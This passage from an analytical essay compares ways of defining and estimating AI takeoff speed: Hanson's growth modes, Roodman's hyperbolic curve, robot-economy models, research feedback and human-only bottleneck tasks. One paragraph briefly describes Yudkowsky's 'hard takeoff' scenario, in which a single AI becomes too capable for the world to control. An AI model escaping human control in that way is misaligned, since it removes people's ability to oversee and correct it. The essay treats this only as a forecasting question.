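AI Impacts is less sure of the older case because the records are sparse. Output grew so little in the 15,000 years before 10,000 BC that a doubling at that pace would have taken about 45,000 years. If growth had been speeding up until then, a doubling would have taken even longer, so an unrecorded 24,000-year doubling seems unlikely.

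The case between 4000 and 3000 BC depends heavily on the estimate of output in 8000 BC. In DeLong's series, output rose by 79% between 8000 and 4000 BC. If the estimate for 8000 BC were a little over a tenth lower, output would have doubled over those 4,000 years and the case would disappear. But that earlier doubling would then become a precedent itself, because output rose only slightly in the 16,000 years before it. The series would therefore still include an unusually sharp speed-up around the start of farming, but at an earlier date. A larger problem is that estimates for this period appear to rest mostly on guesses about population and an assumption that income per person hardly changed.

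A third period, the 300 years after 1300, resembles a precedent but doesn't qualify. Output more than doubled in those years and had not doubled in the 1,200 years before them, but it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was recovery. A collapse followed by a recovery could make the test misleading in future too, since its wording doesn't require AI to cause either doubling.

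Christiano chose the factor of four roughly so that a fast takeoff would be quicker than any historical precedent. He later accepted that he had been wrong about this, although he expects better data to make the early accelerations look milder. Two uncertain cases in prehistory weaken the argument that the economy never speeds up that abruptly, though they don't make a fast takeoff likely. Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts study, has a different objection to the test: the danger from AI could arrive before growth speeds up at all.

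### Other ways to measure the transition

Barnett's survey includes several definitions that don't use output. Yudkowsky's "hard takeoff", also known as "foom", is about how concentrated progress is. In this scenario, a single AI quickly becomes so capable that the rest of the world can't control it. The economist Robin Hanson instead expects progress to be spread across many projects. He thinks AI could make the economy double every few months, though people often describe him as expecting a slow takeoff. Eric Drexler, who expects advanced AI to consist of many specialised services, treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, ranging from the whole world working to improve a system to the system improving only itself.

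Another definition calls takeoff "continuous" if AI's capabilities follow the trend of past progress, but it is hard to decide which period to extrapolate from. Technology advanced much faster in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, so someone in 1800 who extrapolated from the previous hundred years would not have predicted the Industrial Revolution. A curve can also be continuous in the mathematical sense and still rise almost vertically.

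Baumann, in *A framework for thinking about AI timescales*, proposes measuring how long autonomous AI systems take to go from 10% to 90% of world economic activity. He prefers this to measuring from human-level intelligence because by the time AI matches people at every intellectual task, it will probably be far better than them at most. "Human-level AI" would then mark the end of the transition instead of the beginning. If businesses leave capable AI unused, he suggests counting the share of activity it could take over.

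Baumann's measure has no sharp boundary like the one in Christiano's test. In the model of added AI output, AI goes from 10% to 90% of total output when its output grows from a ninth of human output to nine times human output, an 81-fold increase. That takes 3.2 years if AI output quadruples annually, exactly four years if it triples, and 4.8 years if it multiplies by 2.5. The first and last cases differ by only 1.6 years on this measure, but Christiano's test puts them in opposite categories.

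Baumann also distinguishes three kinds of time. Physical time is what a clock measures. Economic time measures growth, counting each doubling of the economy as about 20 years because a doubling takes roughly that long today. Political time measures how much power and social values shift, relative to an ordinary year. Baumann thinks takeoff could plausibly be quick in physical time but much slower in economic or political time. In the model, total output grows ninefold as AI's share of it rises from 10% to 90%, whatever the value of *k*. That is about 63 years of economic time, even if it takes only three or four years of physical time.

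We can infer little about growth from the share of activity alone. AI could replace people in nearly every job while total output kept growing at 3% a year. The transition would then be complete by Baumann's measure, but Christiano's test would not register it because output would not double within four years.

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses another measure in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She considers world output important but thinks it adds complications that the basic argument doesn't need. She supposes that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI improves itself through software for some months while physical technology hardly changes, then develops centuries' worth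 of technology in months or even days. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, so the change takes years and is visible earlier. Many sceptics expect research to speed up only modestly. Like the mature growth rate, Cotra's measure describes the pace of change after AI can do the work, but it leaves out how much of the new technology the economy produces.

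## Estimating the new growth rate from economic history

*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* takes its starting estimate of the mature growth rate from history, which alone suggests that output will double every few days or weeks after the next transition. Such estimates follow a method from Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). Hanson divides history into growth modes, long periods of roughly constant exponential growth, and calculates how much faster each mode grew than the one before. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision unless another version is named.

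### Output since two million BC

Direct estimates of world output cover only the last century or two. For earlier periods, Hanson used the series in DeLong (1998), *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, which multiplies population by income per person. DeLong found that between 1820 and the Second World War, an extra $1,165 of income per person went with an extra percentage point of annual population growth. He assumed that this relationship had always held, and used population growth to estimate earlier incomes.

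DeLong also multiplied output growth since 1800 by four, because about three-quarters of spending now goes on kinds of goods that did not exist then. He describes this adjustment as somewhat arbitrary. Output grew 234-fold between 1800 and 2000 with the adjustment and 59-fold without it, so it accounts for two of the nearly eight doublings in those two centuries. DeLong made no similar adjustment for the new goods that came with farming, so his series probably exaggerates how much more industry sped up growth than farming did.

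For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population estimates of about 10,000 people in 2,000,000 BC and 500,000 in 750,000 BC. DeLong's series has four million people by 10,000 BC. Growing from 10,000 to four million takes 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. The estimated growth rate for the whole hunting era therefore depends largely on a few population estimates.

### Two ways to combine exponentials

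Hanson first modelled output as a sum of exponential terms. A fast-growing term can start too small to notice and still eventually overtake the others. Four terms fitted the data with an average error of 1.8%, but one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, didn't correspond to any obvious era. Hanson thought it was there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

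He therefore tried a "constant elasticity of substitution" (CES) formula, which economists often use to combine inputs. For an old mode *x* and a new mode *y*:

output = (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*)

With *a* = 1 this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the transition sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. The growth rate of output is a weighted average of the two modes' growth rates, with weights *x*^*a* and *y*^*a*. Hanson's best fit has *a* = 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes sense if the two competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry, *a* is only 0.094. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farmers with better technology.

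| Mode | Doubling time, sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson prefers the CES version, which has the same number of free parameters and a total squared error 8.5% smaller. But no one has observed the 6.3-year doubling time it estimates for industry. Even in the 1950s and 1960s, output in DeLong's series doubled only about every 12 years. The formula accounts for the difference by treating today's economy as still halfway between farming and industry. With Hanson's parameters, industry's weight in the average rises from 10% in about 1800 to 90% in the 2230s.

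### From past speed-ups to the next doubling time

Hanson assumes that the next speed-up will resemble an earlier one, so he divides the doubling time of industry by the factor of each past speed-up in turn. To get an extra factor, he adds a growth mode before hunting, in which the brains of the largest animals doubled in size roughly every 34 million years over the last 550 million years.

| Version | Past speed-up | Factor | Next doubling time |
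|---|---|---|---|
| CES | Brains to hunting | about 155 | 2.1 weeks |
| CES | Hunting to farming | about 246 | 1.3 weeks |
| CES | Farming to industry | about 144 | 2.3 weeks |
| Sum | Brains to hunting | about 148 | 0.1 years |
| Sum | Hunting to farming | about 267 | 0.05 years |
| Sum | Farming to unnamed | about 15 | 1 year |
| Sum | Unnamed to industry | about 4 | 4 years |

Hanson calls the CES result "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". That precision comes much more from the choice of formula than from the data, because the plain sum fits the same data almost as well but its longest estimated doubling time is about 80 times its shortest. Output that doubles every four years grows by 18.9% a year, while output that doubles every two weeks multiplies by about 70 million in a year.

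Hanson later became more cautious about whether the change would happen. In May 2000 he wrote that the world economy "will likely" see it within a century. In a later version, which Holden Karnofsky quotes in *A note on historical economic growth*, he wrote "could". In the abstract of another copy of the paper, he concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. He did not become more cautious about the speed, giving a doubling time of "perhaps as short as two weeks" in the May draft and "roughly two weeks or less" in the later version.

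The forecast also depends on the current doubling time it starts from. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson took the economy to be doubling every 15 years, expected growth to become 60 to 250 times faster, and concluded that output would double in a week to a month. But dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. His answer requires a current doubling time of about six years, as in the CES version.

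The same problem affects the 2021 project's starting estimate. If its speed-up factor applies to today's doubling time of about 23 years, Hanson's CES factors give a new doubling time of five to eight weeks, longer than "days to weeks". And if 23 years is the true doubling time of the industrial mode, the speed-up from farming to industry was only about 40-fold, and another speed-up of that size would give a doubling time of seven months. The project's adjustments for the nature of intelligence therefore start from a figure that is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

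Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004) also imagines the transition year by year, assuming that growth is 6% in 2039 and 2040 and that the change is as gradual as the one from farming to industry. Growth is then barely unusual in 2041, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Output rises by about 97% in the four years before 2045, just short of the doubling that Christiano's test requires, so this "gradual" transition counts as a fast takeoff.

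### The same history as a single curve

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, instead models the economy as following one pattern of growth throughout (*On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, 2020). The growth rate rises with output, as in the hyperbolic equation, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are "gentle undulations" around the curve. Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates the strength of the feedback, *b*, at 0.55 (standard error 0.05), so each doubling should take about 68% as long as the one before. His median date for infinite output is 2047.

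Hanson also tried a hyperbolic curve and found that it fit much worse than his growth modes. Its average error was 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004. But he fitted one fixed curve to two million years of data, so a plague or a run of good luck would leave output off the curve for centuries. Roodman adds random shocks at every moment and predicts each observation from the previous one, so each prediction starts from wherever earlier shocks left the economy. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of his predictions. Hanson's models would also be expected to fit more closely than a simple hyperbolic curve because they use eight free parameters to describe 54 data points, while the curve needs only three.

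Roodman better explains why the growth rate changes. More people have more ideas, everyone can use the same idea at once, and the extra output supports still more people. In standard growth models that include this loop, the growth rate rises, and it stays constant only if the economist assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate.

Hanson's plain sum is hard to believe as a literal account. Roodman points out that it implies the process behind industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors. At one doubling every 15 years, that process would have had to begin two million years ago at a tiny fraction of one person's output. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy is large or dense enough, which is more plausible but is not the model he fitted.

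Of the two readings, the growth-mode reading gives a definite mature growth rate to estimate, provided that HLMI brings only one new mode. If the pattern continued, a mode with a two-week doubling time would last eight or nine doublings, or about four months, and the next mode would double output every two or three hours. Roodman notes that such a series of ever-faster modes would also end in a singularity.

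On Roodman's curve there is no steady rate even for four months. With *b* = 0.55, a doubling that takes a year begins a little over three years before the infinite date, and one that takes two weeks begins about six weeks before it. (This path would count as a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, because *b* is well below 2.)

### What the ancient figures can support

Karnofsky thinks accelerating growth fits past data reasonably well, though the fit is ambiguous. He traces much of the debate to Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who doubts that the evidence can settle the matter. Garfinkel finds it hard to believe that an equation with one variable and a few fixed parameters could describe ten thousand years of varied history. He also cites radiocarbon studies that suggest farming caused separate accelerations in different regions. He thinks the most likely alternative is messy growth within each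 era, with a rough upper limit on its rate.

Part of Garfinkel's argument addresses a stronger claim than Roodman's. He tests whether the growth rate was proportional to output, which means *b* = 1. Growth is hyperbolic for any *b* above zero, so evidence against *b* = 1 does not rule out Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

DeLong's own series allows a rough comparison of the two readings:

| Period | Average doubling time | Without the adjustment for new goods |
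|---|---|---|
| 3000–2000 BC | 1,080 years | same |
| 2000–1000 BC | 930 years | same |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 650 years | same |
| AD 1–1000 | 1,070 years | same |
| 1000–1500 | 680 years | same |
| 1500–1800 | 190 years | same |
| 1800–1900 | 38 years | 60 years |
| 1900–1950 | 26 years | 36 years |
| 1950–2000 | 15 years | 18 years |

There is no clear acceleration for the first four thousand years. Output rose about ninefold between the middle of the third millennium BC and AD 500, so with *b* = 0.55 the doubling time should have fallen by about 70%, but it hardly changed, which looks more like a steady farming mode. After 1500, growth accelerates for centuries, which looks more like Roodman's curve, although Hanson's CES formula can also produce this pattern. Fitted only to data up to 1700, Roodman's model gives a probability of about one in ten to output as high as it was in 1820, which is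 mildly surprising but does not refute the model.

The early rows are weak evidence, however. DeLong inferred income from population growth, so any error in the population estimates also affects the income estimates. He observes that most authorities agree about ancient populations but warns that their agreement doesn't make the estimates correct. For around 5000 BC, one authority's estimate is eight times as large as the others. An eightfold error would be three doublings, out of only seven or eight in the whole farming era.

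The evidence for a steady growth rate is weaker for the hunting era. In the older estimates that Hanson discarded, population doubled about every 230,000 years until 300,000 BC, and then every 160,000 years until 25,000 BC. The estimates he used instead are consistent with a steady rate throughout. However, the geneticists he relied on reported only that they "cannot reject exponential growth", which does not establish that growth was exponential.

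### Two transitions, or three

Even with perfect data, Hanson would have only two speed-ups of human output to learn from, by factors of 246 and 144 in the CES version. If speed-up factors follow a lognormal distribution, a standard 95% prediction interval based on those two factors puts the next doubling time anywhere from under an hour to about twelve years, a range that includes almost every view about takeoff.

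Including the growth of animal brains as a third case narrows the interval to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the statistical precision therefore depends on treating the size of the largest brains on Earth as the same sort of quantity as world output, though Hanson admits the two are not directly comparable. He has elsewhere suggested the expansion of the universe as an even earlier growth mode, but calls the evidence for these older eras very speculative.

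The method would have done fairly well in 1700. Someone who knew the farming doubling time of 909 years and the two earlier speed-ups would have predicted a new doubling time of four to six years. The fastest sustained growth since then has doubled output about every 12 years, and the current doubling time is about 23 years. The forecast would have been two to six times too fast, which is respectable for such a large change, though this is only one success.

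Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to data that stopped in 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the actual 37-fold. The CES version predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry about 40 years too late. Its doubling time for industry was almost the same, 6.4 years instead of 6.3, and Hanson concluded that growth rates are easier to estimate than dates. But the data already included a century of industrial growth, so the test doesn't show that anyone could estimate the speed of a growth mode before it began.

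Karnofsky sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow a regular pattern, but if they do, he considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. He notes that both readings imply dramatic acceleration this century, with growth reaching physical limits fairly soon afterward.

### Growth since the 1960s

Growth has not accelerated for about 60 years. In the 1960s it was between 5% and 6% a year, depending on whether one includes DeLong's adjustment for new goods. Output has doubled about three times since 1965. On Roodman's curve, three doublings should roughly triple the growth rate, to over 15%, but the International Monetary Fund forecasts growth of 3.1% for 2026.

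Both models also overestimate current growth. A simplified version of Roodman's curve, without random shocks and with output becoming infinite in 2047, gives growth of about 9% in 2026. Hanson's CES formula gives about 5.9%. A fair comparison with Hanson should include DeLong's adjustment, which added about 0.7 percentage points a year in the 1990s, but that raises actual growth only to about 3.8%.

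Earlier extrapolations of accelerating growth have failed in the same way. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that extrapolating from data for 1300 to 1950 gives infinite growth in the later twentieth century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues projected that world population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They seem to have chosen the day as a joke, but their curve fitted two thousand years of data well. Coefficient Giving notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

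The slowdown is a bigger problem for a single curve than for growth modes, since growth within a mode should be roughly constant. But it does suggest that Hanson's plain sum, which gives a doubling time of 15 years, describes the industrial era better than the 6.3 years he prefers. The plain sum, which has the slower estimate for today's mode, also gives a much wider range of forecasts for the next one.

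The slowdown also has a good explanation that leaves room for growth to accelerate again. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, attributes it to the demographic transition. For most of history, higher output led to more people and therefore to more ideas. That link broke once families began to have fewer children as they grew richer. HLMI could restore it by letting an economy turn extra output into extra machine workers. If Davidson is right, we can use the historical curve to learn how growth behaves when higher output leads to more labour, but we can't use its dates to predict when HLMI will arrive.

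### The forecast for 2025

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper mainly about a model of machine labour, cites his 1998 work on historical trends for a "median prediction" that the economy would move to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025, or growth of between 41% and 100% a year. The International Monetary Fund's figure for 2025 is 3.5%, a doubling time of about 20 years. Growth in 2026 also shows no sign that the transition has begun.

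Hanson's median date was too early, but a median has even odds of being too early and he mentioned "large uncertainties", so the miss is not decisive. He was vaguer in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a June 1998 message to a mailing list, which said the transition might come within about 50 years and bring a doubling time of between one month and four years. That forecast remains open until about 2048.

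The speed he predicted is still untested, since no new growth mode has begun. Between 1998 and May 2000, his favoured doubling time fell from one or two years to about two weeks, a factor of roughly 40, even though there was no new transition to learn from. By then he had adopted new estimates of prehistoric population and probably the CES formula.

The estimated date of very fast growth depended just as much on the method. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), Hanson extrapolated a different historical trend, the rising share of the world's capital that goes into making more capital, and projected that very fast growth would not arrive until about 2150.

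## Deriving the new growth rate from models of an automated economy

Hanson's past growth modes are consistent with a next doubling time of anything from under an hour to about twelve years. Economists can also estimate the new growth rate from assumptions about how an economy would produce things once machines could do people's work. Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* does this by letting computers fill human jobs in a standard model of economic growth.

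### Hanson's model of machine labour

In the model, output *Y* depends on the level of technology *A*, labour *L*, computers *M* and all other capital *K*, which includes factories, roads and education:

*Y* = *A* · *L*^α · *K*^β · *M*^γ

The exponents measure how much each input matters, so 1% more labour raises output by α%. Hanson assumes the exponents add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

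Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to replace them. At first these machines are too expensive to build, and ordinary computers only make people more productive. As prices fall, the machines become worth buying, and investors buy them until they earn the same return as ordinary computers. From that point labour gets cheaper as fast as computers do.

If interest rates are constant, output grows at a steady rate:

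growth = (*g*_A + α · *g*_H + γ · *c*) / (1 − β − γ)

Here *g*_A is the growth rate of technology, *g*_H is the growth rate of the human population, and *c* is the rate at which computer prices fall. When machines take over all human jobs, labour's exponent moves to computers, so γ becomes α + γ and α becomes zero.

Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. Technology improves by 1% a year, the population grows by 1.5%, and computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous fall of 34.66% a year. Before and after machines replace labour, growth is:

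- Before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.3466) / 0.48 = 4.3%
- After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.3466) / 0.23 = 45%

These are continuous rates, so at 45% output rises by about 57% over a year. The first three rows below are Hanson's cases, and the last two apply his formula to other trends in computer prices.

| Who does the work | Computer prices | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do all human jobs | halve every 2 years | 4.3% | 16 years |
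| Human-only jobs keep a 5% share | halve every 2 years | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines do every job | halve every 2 years | 45% | 18 months |
| Machines do every job | halve every 2.5 years | 37% | 23 months |
| Machines do every job | stop falling | 4.3% | 16 years |

The second row allows for services that people want only from other people, perhaps because being served by a real human carries status. A 5% share of such jobs slows growth but leaves it about seven times as fast as before.

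As the last row shows, the fast growth comes from the falling price of computers, on which a quarter of the economy depends after automation. If that price stopped falling, a fully automated economy would grow no faster than today's, so the 45% figure rests mostly on a forecast of computer prices.

The new growth rate also depends on how close the exponents come to adding up to 1. When Hanson raises all three by 20%, and slows the growth of technology so that the economy still starts at about today's rate, the new doubling time falls from 18 months to less than six. He calls his estimates conservative, and in this respect they are. He also assumes that capital never wears out and that new machines are ready for use immediately, which raises the level of output but not its steady growth rate.

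In another version, technology improves as the economy's cumulative output grows, and computers get cheaper as people use more of them. Hanson chooses the strength of this learning so that output still doubles every 16 years at first. If labour's exponent then falls only from 0.25 to 0.241, output doubles every 13 months. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating. The model is too sensitive to this exponent to give a reliable growth rate. Since 2001, computers have probably taken over more work than these small drops represent, with no visible effect on world growth.

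### An economy of robots

Trammell's robot economy is simpler because it leaves out human workers. If *K* robots can each build *A* robots a year, or other goods of the same value, and a share *s* of output goes into new robots, the economy adds *sAK* robots a year, and so:

growth = *sAK* / *K* = *sA*

If a share *d* of the robots wears out each year, growth is *sA* − *d*. Unlike Hanson's economy, this one can grow quickly without better technology, because doubling the robots doubles output. With *A* = 1, *s* = 0.25 and *d* = 0, output grows at a continuously compounded 25% a year and doubles in under three years.

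Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note for the think tank Forethought, estimated how fast robots could multiply with today's physical technology and plenty of AI to direct them. They used two methods:

- **Factories.** American manufacturing produces value equal to about 48% of its physical capital each year. Factories that made only more factories would therefore double in about two years. That figure leaves out the cost of human labour, but Davidson and Hadshar expect running day and night to outweigh this. Very capable AI managers could then shorten the doubling time to about a year or less.
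- **Humanoid robots.** A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and was twice as productive as the average worker could do $240,000 of work, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. Robot makers would also have to build new factories, which raises the estimate to one or two years, and free AI labour brings it back to about one.

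The number of robots in the world most recently doubled in six years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that production currently doubles about every three years on average, and finds that output can't rise much above its trend until new factories open. The supply of high-precision gears would also limit production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year for now, about 30 times as many as are currently made.

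A one-year doubling time for robots assumes that robots and factories make only more of themselves, so output would double more slowly if some of it were consumed. If an economy put a quarter of its output into new robots and factories and consumed the rest, the same technology would double output every four years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar adjustment in a toy example, in which automated factories that could double in two years take about two and a half if only 75% of them are making factories.

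Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, asked instead how cheap a machine worker would have to be. In their model labour has an exponent of 0.7 and other capital 0.3, and technology stands still. Output grows by more than 30% a year if the hardware and electricity to replace one worker cost no more than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

At 2023 prices, and using a middle estimate of how much computation the human brain does, Erdil and Besiroglu put the cost of the chips needed to replace one worker at about $15,000. The economy would then need to save at least 20% of its output, as many countries have done. If the brain does ten times as much computation, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save all of its output. Cheaper chips would lower the required saving. But Erdil and Besiroglu leave out the cost of robot bodies. Adding a $100,000 robot for every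 worker replaced would raise the required saving to over 80% of output, or to about a third if each robot did the work of six people, as Davidson and Hadshar assume.

### The octopus argument

These figures assume current technology. Better technology would raise *A*, and Trammell argues that the upper limit on *A* is extremely high. An octopus is an intelligent animal that can reproduce at a rate of 250,000 times a year, so it is evidently physically possible for complex machines to copy themselves that fast. He considers this a very loose lower bound on the limit, because evolution may not have found the fastest design, and because an octopus egg has to build a whole octopus by itself, whereas robots could divide the work along a specialised supply chain.

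With any ordinary saving rate, he gets growth six or seven orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above today's. That can mean two very different things:

- If a population multiplies by 250,000 over a whole year, its annual growth is about 25 million per cent, but its average doubling time is 20 days.
- If *A* is 250,000 in the formula *sA* and robots build only robots, the population doubles every minute and a half. The formula lets each new robot start building others as soon as it exists, so growth compounds continuously.

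Newly hatched octopuses can't lay eggs straight away, so 20 days is the better estimate from the biological evidence, and it is close to other estimates. Davidson and Hadshar looked for the fastest-breeding animals with brains, since bacteria may be too simple to build a modern economy. Because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, they conclude that robots might eventually double in days or weeks. Hanson's preferred estimate from history was about two weeks.

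The agreement between these numbers is not strong confirmation, because animals make copies of one body out of food, while a robot economy has to produce every kind of machine it uses, as well as the mines and power stations that supply them. Trammell's supply chain could help with this, but every extra stage adds time before a new robot can help build the next one.

He gives a second argument for very fast growth that doesn't depend on biology. If robots could do everything people do 100 times as fast, they could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten. At 3% a year, output grows about 19-fold in a century. Fitting that growth into one year would mean doubling output every twelve weeks. This assumes that without robots people would have kept up 3% growth for a thousand years, which would make output nearly seven trillion times as large. It also assumes that no important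 step in developing technology has to wait for a previous one to finish.

### When machines also do the research

*Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021) set the threshold that much of the later literature uses. Davidson calls growth "explosive" if world output grows by 30% a year, about ten times today's rate and enough to double output every two to three years. Electrification took Britain and the United States about 70 years, and at ten times the pace it would have taken seven.

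The threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish output that doubles every two years from output that doubles every two weeks. Erdil and Besiroglu also require only one year in which world output is at least 30% above its previous maximum. This excludes recoveries from disasters but includes brief booms, so explosive growth in their sense doesn't guarantee a high mature growth rate.

Davidson's main argument is that AI researchers could restore the feedback between population and ideas that sped up growth in the past. Erdil and Besiroglu give a condition for when this makes growth accelerate. Let output be

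*Y* = *A* · *K*^*d*

where *K* includes all the machines that do people's work, and *d* is 1 if doubling the machines doubles output. New ideas get harder to find, so doubling the effort that goes into research improves technology by less than a factor of two. Call the factor 2^*m*. If the economy doubles both its machines and its research effort, output rises in the long run by a factor of 2^(*d*+*m*). Growth accelerates if output more than doubles, which requires

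*d* + *m* > 1

Estimates for the United States by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put *m* at about 0.32. The condition then holds for any *d* above 0.68. With *d* = 1, doubling all inputs multiplies output by two and a half, and the extra output pays for more machines and research.

This growth is hyperbolic but fairly gentle. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, these values correspond to a feedback strength *b* of about 0.24, so each doubling takes about 85% as long as the one before, compared with 68% on Roodman's historical curve. If the first doubling after full automation takes 2.6 years, as it does at 30% growth, output would rise about 50-fold over the next ten years before it first doubled within a single year. This easily passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. It also means that the eventual growth rate depends heavily on how far output can rise before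 it reaches physical limits.

Improvements in AI itself could come sooner and faster than improvements in technology generally. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) sets out the usual model, in which AI already does research as well as people and the number of computers is fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. Progress accelerates if the gain from these researchers, after allowing for duplicated work, more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

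Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption that AI can already do all the research. In his model AI has to become more efficient at the tasks it can do and also able to do more tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold research back. If only the range of tasks improves, the same computers are spread ever more thinly. For each kind of progress he estimates how many times it doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Both numbers must be above 1 for an explosion:

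| Kind of progress | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Range of tasks AI can do | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |
| Efficiency on those tasks | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

When Tadepalli draws values at random from the plausible ranges, an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of cases. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten. The model doesn't cover the need for computing power for training or experiments, which could also prevent an explosion.

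The 2021 project's method derives hyperbolic economic growth from an intelligence explosion, and this result puts the odds of that explosion at about even. Tadepalli models AI progress rather than economic output, so the result doesn't support the step from an intelligence explosion to hyperbolic growth. A 2026 working paper by Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek comes closer to addressing that step by treating AI as one sector in a feedback loop that runs through the whole economy.

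Ord also raises a problem with the word "hyperbolic". Models of accelerating progress usually use the hyperbolic equation, which reaches infinity at a finite date, but growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. For example, if the rate of progress is *A* log *A*, the logarithm of *A* grows exponentially. Growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the time for each pass around the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero.

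One trip around the loop might take as long as training a new model for software, but for the physical economy it includes building a factory. The lead time for a high-tech factory or power station is one to three years, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, though Tesla built its Shanghai factory in ten months. Robots could shorten this a great deal, but probably not to zero. Ord expects faster-than-exponential growth to end once they can't shorten it any further. The economy would then have a steady growth rate, which one could reasonably call mature.

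### Weak links and human-only work

All these models give fast growth because machines can replace people nearly everywhere. The most common objection is that people will still have to do some tasks, and that these will limit growth in the rest of the economy. Economists sometimes call such tasks "weak links". Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, among others, have studied AI and growth with models built from many separate tasks.

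The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily the economy can use more of one thing to make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0 nothing can make up for a missing input. Below 1, a task that stays scarce takes a growing share of spending as everything else becomes abundant. Suppose that a share *f* of tasks stays with people, that machines provide practically unlimited amounts of the rest, and that workers whose tasks disappear move to those that remain. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, output then rises by a factor of

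(1/*f*)^(1/(1−σ))

| Tasks left to people | σ = 1/3 | σ = 1/2 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 16 | 100 |
| 10% | 32 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 5% | 89 | 400 | 22,000 |

Estimates of how easily capital replaces labour in the United States range from 0.45 to 0.87, so Erdil and Besiroglu consider σ = 1/3 pessimistic. They accept that people may always prefer human therapists, teachers or chess players, but think these preferences apply to only 5% to 10% of current tasks. With σ at 0.7, output would still rise by three to four orders of magnitude. Even the most pessimistic case in the table gives an eightfold rise, which would count as explosive growth if it took less than about eight years.

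Unlimited machine labour is a generous assumption. By their estimate, all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million simulated workers. A more serious problem is that each number in the table is a one-off gain. Once output has risen 100-fold, for example, it stops rising until people get better at the remaining tasks or machines take over more of them. An economy with permanent weak links could grow very fast for a decade and then slow to 2% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu's reply shows that weak links need not prevent explosive growth, but it doesn't show that growth would be fast after the technology matures.

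In Hanson's model, output doubles every 27 months indefinitely even with a 5% share of human-only jobs, because his production function has an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. This keeps the share of human-only work at 5% however scarce that work becomes. If σ were below 1, the share would climb towards 100%, and growth would slow towards the rate at which human-only work could grow. The long-run effect of human-only work therefore depends more on how easily other inputs can replace it than on its share today.

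Weak links also affect when growth happens. Suppose σ = 1/2 and machines take over another 1% of today's tasks each year. Output rises by only 2% a year from this source in the first ten years, but by 15% a year between years 80 and 90 and 32% a year in the following five years. The last tasks matter most because automating each one removes one of the few remaining bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu use this pattern to answer the objection that automation will be too gradual for explosive growth. Their answer works only if automation eventually reaches nearly every task, and physical work that needs general-purpose robots is an obvious place for automation to stall.

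Unreliable AI would have much the same effect as human-only services. If companies can't trust AI to act as they intend, they may keep people in charge of important decisions, and those decisions would become the scarce input. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that leaving a quarter of tasks to people could well prevent explosive growth if σ is about 1/3.

### Land, energy and materials

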